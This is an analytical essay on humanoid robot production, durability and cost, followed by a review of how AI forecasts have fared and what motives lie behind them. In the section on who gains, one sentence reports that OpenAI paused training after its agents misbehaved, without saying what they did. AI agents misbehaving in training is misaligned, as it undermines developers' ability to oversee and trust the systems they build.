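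On October 21 Tesla announced that it had started production on the Fremont line. In its quarterly update, it called this stage "Early Ramp", according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that Tesla gave no output, order or revenue figures for Optimus and left its capacity blank. Tesla said the robots proved that its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product, but this does not show whether they can do enough work to be worth buying.

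Musk was more cautious on the earnings call. He expected Tesla to need "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach 20,000 robots a week (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He expected to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and durability as unsolved, and agreed that the hand was the main difficulty. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but withstand constant wear, and unlike skin they don't heal.

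At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla would be producing about a million humanoids a year in 2027. Smart Analytics Global and IDC each expect about half a million from all makers together in 2030, so if Tesla reaches that rate, their forecasts are far too low. To get there from 400 a week, Tesla would have to double its output about every nine weeks for a year. Its output seems to have grown faster than that over the summer, but from a very small base.

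Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and that production can move only as fast as the slowest of them. Even if each part had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being faulty, just 37% of robots would leave the line without a faulty part. Car makers buy many of their parts from established suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain", Musk said in an earlier call, according to a transcript on AllMind. Tesla also faces limits on the supply of rare-earth magnets from China, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

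Tesla may also be its own largest customer for a while. It wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because it has no robots at work that could collect data the way its cars do. At 400 a week, building them would take six months to a year. High production in 2027 could therefore mean that Tesla is still trying to teach the robots.

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected the company to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). He also said Optimus could start reaching homes in about a year, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026). Six weeks earlier, he had said industrial customers would come first, at about the same date. A robot that is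 only just ready for supervised factory work is unlikely to be ready for homes in the same quarter.

### Robots in the home

1X planned to put its humanoids into homes by the end of 2026. The robot is light and has yielding joints so that a fall does less harm, but 1X told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children couldn't join the test programme. Understanding AI expects the first home deployments to be quite limited, and some to depend heavily on remote control, which 1X already uses when a robot can't manage alone.

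The number of homes with robots will therefore be a poor measure of progress. A better one is how many minutes a person spends controlling the robot remotely for each hour it works. At 50 minutes, the company is selling remote cleaning. If that falls to five within a year, the robots are learning, and a home robot would look much closer than Holson's estimate of at least six years implies.

### Heat, wear and falls

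An electric motor's turning force is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the force quadruples the heat. A person can stand still on straight legs with little effort, while a crouching robot's knee motors have to push constantly, even when nothing moves. When researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that made a humanoid copy an operator's movements, the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially in tasks that required crouching. If they ran it too long, the robot shut down and collapsed.

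Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a Unitree G1 used to carry a box of a couple of kilograms for five minutes at most and then rest for 30 to 60, so it worked 8% to 14% of the time. Operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest, so the robot works 33% to 60% of the time. An employer who needs one robot always at work would still have to buy two or three. The G1 is built to be cheap, so robots with better motors may need less rest, and the improvement within a year or two shows that engineers can reduce the rest needed.

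Faults caused by wear take longer to find. A few of Agility Robotics' Digit robots began to fall over after they had been with customers for a while. One leg failed whenever the robot crouched and worked again once it stood up. Agility's Pras Velagapudi told Understanding AI that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing until a crouch could pull a cable loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps.

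Makers can't always find such faults faster by testing more robots. Suppose a random fault strikes once in 1,000 hours on average. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−T/1000)

which falls to 5% at about 3,000 hours. A hundred robots can log those hours in little more than a day. But a gear that wears out after 1,000 hours will look perfect in all hundred, because each has run for only 30. The maker has to run one for 1,000 hours, or six weeks without a break, and do so again after each redesign. Musk's worry that Optimus might wear out after a month of use concerns this kind of failure. Such tests add months to a schedule, and possibly years if many parts fail in turn, but hardly decades.

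A legged robot also falls when its motors stop, and a full-size one can hit the ground with several hundred joules of energy. In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus fell backwards at a demonstration in Miami. According to *Tesla Aktie* (2026), its hand movements as it fell started a debate about whether somebody was controlling it remotely.

Agility plans to operate its robots outside their enclosures by making them slow down or stop when a person comes near. This is safer but reduces their working time in a busy aisle. Other makers use wheels because a wheeled base stays upright without power. It is also cheaper, but it can't climb stairs.

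### What an hour of robot work costs

Low purchase prices make humanoids look cheap, but a robot's hourly cost also depends on how much it works, how fast it is and how much help it needs:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ hours worked + operator's wage ÷ robots per operator) ÷ speed

The inputs to this estimate are assumptions. A robot that costs $50,000, within the G1's present price range, lasts three years and works 40% of the time would work about 10,500 hours, at about $5 an hour. A remote operator who earns $20 an hour and looks after four robots adds another $5 an hour per robot. At a quarter of human speed, the robot needs four hours to do one hour of a person's work, so the employer pays about $39 for that work before repairs, power and installation, compared with $20 if the operator did it on site.

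| Change to the example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $39 |
| Robot costs half as much | $30 |
| Robot works 80% of the time | $30 |
| Operator looks after eight robots | $29 |
| Robot works at half human speed | $20 |
| Robot needs no operator | $19 |
| Every robot needs its own operator | $99 |
| Installation and upkeep double the cost of the robot | $58 |

Speed matters most because every other cost is divided by it. Doubling the robot's speed halves the cost of its work, while halving its price saves only about a quarter. Even if the robot were free, the operator would cost $20 an hour in this example. Musk's suggested price of about $20,000 for Optimus, which Tesla hasn't confirmed, would therefore lower the cost only to $28 an hour.

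Some of the example's assumptions favor robots. On Physical Intelligence's chores, a robot took 8 to 19 times as long as a person per success, which would put the cost between $78 and $185. Understanding AI reports that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it, so the last row of the table may also be too low. More general robots would need less setup, but finding out why a neural network failed can be expensive. But an employer may gladly pay $39 for work that is dangerous or that nobody will do at night, and Tesla has chosen such jobs for its first customers.

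### The self-driving precedent

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote in 2026 that learning for robot manipulation feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence, which gave them four and a half years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years.

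Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis in 11 cities. They crash less often than human drivers in the areas they cover. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. Tesla expected to sell a few in December 2026, five years after Ford's date. When a Cybercab gets stuck, a remote operator moves it, according to Infobae. Tesla's fleet had covered nearly two million miles without supervision by October and was growing quickly, according to the company's post in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

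Besides making cars that drove well, self-driving companies had to deal with rare situations, legal resistance and fleet maintenance. Makers of humanoid robots will face similar problems in unfamiliar buildings.

The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic for some uses. A humanoid's mistake is less likely to kill someone, a warehouse owner can fence off its work area, and a robot that drops a box can often pick it up again. For a general-purpose robot, though, the comparison may be too optimistic. Self-driving companies could buy a car that already ran reliably for years and had to automate one task. A humanoid's maker also has to develop the machine, and the robot is supposed to do hundreds of tasks.

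### What better AI would fix

Better AI would most improve the inputs that dominate the cost example. A robot that chose its movements well would work faster and need an operator less often, and one that generalised better would also cost less to install. In the Chinese pharmacy warehouse, Galbot's robot took about 40 seconds to put each item into a chute, although the company said newer installations were twice as fast.

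AI can help only a little with heat and wear. A better controller could keep the knees straighter, rest a hot motor before it shuts down and grip no harder than necessary. AI models may also help engineers design gears and cooling, shortening the time between prototypes. But the six-week wear test would take just as long, manufacturers would still need a supply of magnets, and a full-size robot would fall with the same force.

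So the benefit of better AI will depend on where the robot works. A wheeled robot in a fenced warehouse doesn't have to balance and has no legs to overheat. If its software improved as fast as language models have, it could spread quickly, provided its hands are durable enough. A walking robot in a family home needs the same software, but it must also be durable, avoid overheating and not injure a child if it falls. Even if a language model reached human level in 2028, much of that engineering would remain.

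## How past forecasts turned out, and who gains from them

Ford forecast a mass-produced car without a steering wheel for 2021, one of many AI forecasts whose date has passed. A fair record of such forecasts lists the same things for developers and critics: what each person predicted, the date they gave and what had happened by then.

### Forecasts that came due

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 12 prominent predictions. By August 15, 2026, it had settled five, with one hit and four misses. AI models check the site's verdicts, which are therefore best read as a starting point.

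| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021 | The number of US radiologists rose 17% from 2014 to 2023 |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Nothing close |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Programmers took them up; few others did |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Over 80% at his own company by May 2026 |
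| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | A Google DeepMind model reached the gold standard with 35 points out of 42 |

Musk was the furthest off. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes an expert about five hours.

Whether Altman's forecast came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce, and he had said only that it might happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025. They also quote Anthropic's claim that Claude Code, its programming agent, was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September. Amodei got the date wrong, but Anthropic came near his figure within months. The share across the industry is probably lower, since few companies use AI as heavily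 as an AI developer does.

Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site scores his forecast by the number of radiologists. That shows his career advice was bad, but it doesn't test whether the software could read scans better than a person. Many forecasts about AI combine a claim about ability with a claim about jobs, and the claim about jobs can be wrong even when the claim about ability is right.

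A hit rate of one in five probably makes AI forecasters look worse than they are, because the site picks the claims that attract the most attention. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten forecasts a year for the following 12 months and grades them itself. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

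### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus claims a much better score, counting 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He then made several for 2026, most of which could be scored by early December.

He predicted no AGI in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 prediction is almost certain to hold under the definition he shares with Hassabis, which includes physical skill. He also said that home robots such as Optimus and Figure would be "all demo and very little product". That has held up too, since Tesla hadn't shown its newest Optimus in public by late October and 1X still relies on remote operators when its home robot gets stuck.

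Marcus's prediction about money looks worse. He wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, although Zvi reports in *AI #193* that the company struggled to raise the money. Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so nobody can call the prediction wrong until valuations have gone a long time without falling.

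He also wrongly doubted that many people would publicly disagree with him about AGI in 2026 or 2027. Altman disagreed in August, and in November a well-known team of forecasters put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

A high hit rate says little about skill if the questions are easy. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030. Someone who had predicted every January since 2020 that it wouldn't arrive that year would have been right ten times out of eleven, and would have given no warning of the one year that mattered. Forecasters deal with this by stating probabilities and using a measure such as the Brier score,

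(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, a person who gave it 1% scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01, so being very sure earned almost nothing. If it had arrived, the first would have scored 0.98 and the second 0.81. Neither Marcus nor the executives gave probabilities for the forecasts above, so nobody can score them this way.

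Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough public record of his forecasts of any critic. On January 1, 2018, he made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, he concluded that the predictions had held up well and that he had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already written the key paper. Language models fit both parts of that prediction, though Brooks says he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

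He admits he didn't foresee how quickly flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, which is growth of 38% a year, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology. If humanoid production grew that fast, it would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to about 80,000 in 2030, still far short of the makers' boldest promises. Putting 13 million robots into American homes by then would take growth of about 280% a year.

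One of Brooks's newer judgements already looks doubtful. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered for driverless cars in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla's Cybercab now carries passengers in two cities. Brooks might put this in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the real thing but depend on undisclosed human help. The category is reasonable, because companies do hide such help, but it also lets Brooks decide when one of his own misses doesn't count.

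Developers tend to forecast nearer dates than critics do. A prediction that something will happen "by the end of 2025" can be checked as soon as the year is over. Brooks's prediction that robots' hands will still be "pathetic compared to human hands" after 2036 can't be confirmed for another ten years, and LeCun's prediction that human-level AI is a decade away is also pending. The developers' longer list of failed forecasts is therefore partly due to the dates they chose.

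### A scenario marked by its own authors

The most detailed forecast on the developers' side of the timeline dispute came from outside the companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project. In 2021 he had published a similar forecast for the years to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls that earlier forecast a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. This assessment is not independent, because the blog belongs to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

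The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers. When the team published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected news articles that had described the team as confident in 2027.

Their grading method compares the scenario's pace with the real one. If a measure was supposed to rise by ten points and rose by five, its pace is 0.5. The date at which reality reaches an event in the scenario is then

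start + (months from start to the event in the scenario) ÷ pace

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, from about month 21 to month 33. The table shows when the takeoff would happen at different paces.

| Pace | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

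In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75%, according to a note they added to their post. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The results behind the average were very uneven. The authors had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's annual revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged over categories to keep those seven from dominating. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

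Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to the scenario's main claim, how much AI speeds up AI research, the forecasters' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. This objection was strong in early 2026 because the scenario depends on that speedup, and data-centre construction isn't evidence that it has started.

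Then METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, which would put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the estimated chance of such a speed-up by then was below 4% even in the fastest version of their model.

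Other measures are still far behind the scenario. In a central version of its model, AI reached an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is four to ten hours if it is between a tenth and a quarter of its 50% horizon. The scenario also had the leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026, twice OpenAI's valuation in November. Either AI can speed up research with much shorter tasks than the scenario's model assumed, or METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, and METR's redacted report doesn't show which.

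### What independent forecasters expect

Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI has moved by decades. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs his median as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. He moved it later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Since late 2020, though, it has mostly stayed within a few years of 2030, so his expected wait for AGI has shrunk over time, as it should in a real forecast, instead of always being ten years.

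His team now forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones but no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, all the authors thought the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog puts Kokotajlo's August estimate of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 at 23%, well below the 35% to 65% that the team gave in November.

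Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several methods, and most of the results fall between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is limited support for the dates, because the methods draw on a small body of evidence, much of it from METR's report or from Anthropic's own figures on how productive its staff feel. An error in that evidence would shift several of the results together. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and that the modelling may contain mistakes.

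Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same autumn. His figures from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing shorter tasks than METR's trend predicts. He says the length of real research task that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied, so the gap between the forecasts and the results is widening.

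Larger groups expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, assuming it would, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, said 2047. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was also 2047.

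| Forecast | What has to exist | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus, easier question | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
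| Metaculus, harder question | "First general" AI, including a robot that builds a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professional in all desk jobs, on sale | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2023 | 2047 |

The institute's experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, with half of that chance falling before 2050. That gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the date at which the total chance passes 50% must be some years later. Many people misread 2050 as that date.

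Forecasters have erred in both directions over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by December, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. In 2026, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. In September, Astra passed one forecaster's year-end guess for time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

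AI programs may soon help forecast AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. They did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Most forecasts of AGI are conditional on something, such as the absence of a slowdown.

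### Definitions or disagreement

Forecasts vary with the definition used, even when the people and their beliefs stay much the same. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the harder question is about four years later than for the easier one. In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for the full automation of labour is 69 years later than for machines that can do every task.

Top-expert-dominating AI is a more demanding standard of skill than the institute's, so any such system would meet the institute's definition once it was on sale at an acceptable price. Yet the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, while the institute's panel gives about a 40% chance of meeting its easier definition by 2050. Different definitions can't explain this gap of more than twenty years, because the harder standard has the earlier forecast.

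The price condition might account for a year or two of it. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August it said that its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point and that all future ones would describe the fastest feasible progress. Someone who expected laws to delay AGI by five years could agree with the project on every technical question and still give a later date.

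The panel also answered before Astra came out and before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Some members would presumably give earlier dates now, as Lifland did, but nobody has asked them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether faster research will keep producing further speedups, which the median expert seems to doubt.

### Who gains

Critics often attribute short timelines to financial interest. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to follow. Both need investors to fund computing on a scale that only makes sense if AI becomes far more useful, and employees who own shares also gain if investors believe it will. An executive who said AGI was thirty years away would find it much harder to raise billions of dollars this year.

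Developers have also done things that this motive doesn't explain. OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved, Anthropic delayed its next model by weeks, and Amodei has asked Congress for mandatory waiting periods. These actions don't prove sincerity, because the delays were short and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Strict rules might also hurt smaller rivals more than the companies that proposed them. Still, a company interested only in its share price would be unlikely to ask the government to make it delay its products.

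Some people give similar dates with less to gain. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, risking about $2 million in shares, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, so he still has a financial stake, but the pause he wants could cost him money. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a reasonable chance, speaking for himself, that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government.

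These people are not fully independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra and many members changed their minds after reading the same METR report. Critics also question METR's independence, because it can examine Anthropic only with the company's permission. A nonprofit that warns of danger also has an interest in doing so, since alarm tends to attract donations and attention.

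The sceptics have interests as well. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on the models' failures. Dismissing every forecast made by someone with a financial interest would rule out nearly all the well-known ones on both sides.

What an interest does change is how much the statement itself counts as evidence. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that AGI will arrive by 2028. An executive would announce this date 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because the announcement helps either way. Hearing it should raise the listener's belief only to

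(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 22%

Suppose instead that the speaker loses money by making the claim, and would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The same calculation then gives a 60% probability that the claim is true. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a statement from someone who gains by making it provides almost no evidence for the claim but doesn't count against it. Critics who expect AGI later because of Altman's motive are therefore mistaken.

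The calculation applies to statements made without data that others can check. Once a company publishes such data, its motives matter much less. Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof, for example, without trusting Anthropic. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, but they may not show whether it is overstated or understated. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the speed-up from AI. An approaching stock-market listing would give the company a reason to exaggerate the speed-up, while its safety policy, which attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration, would give it a reason to understate it.
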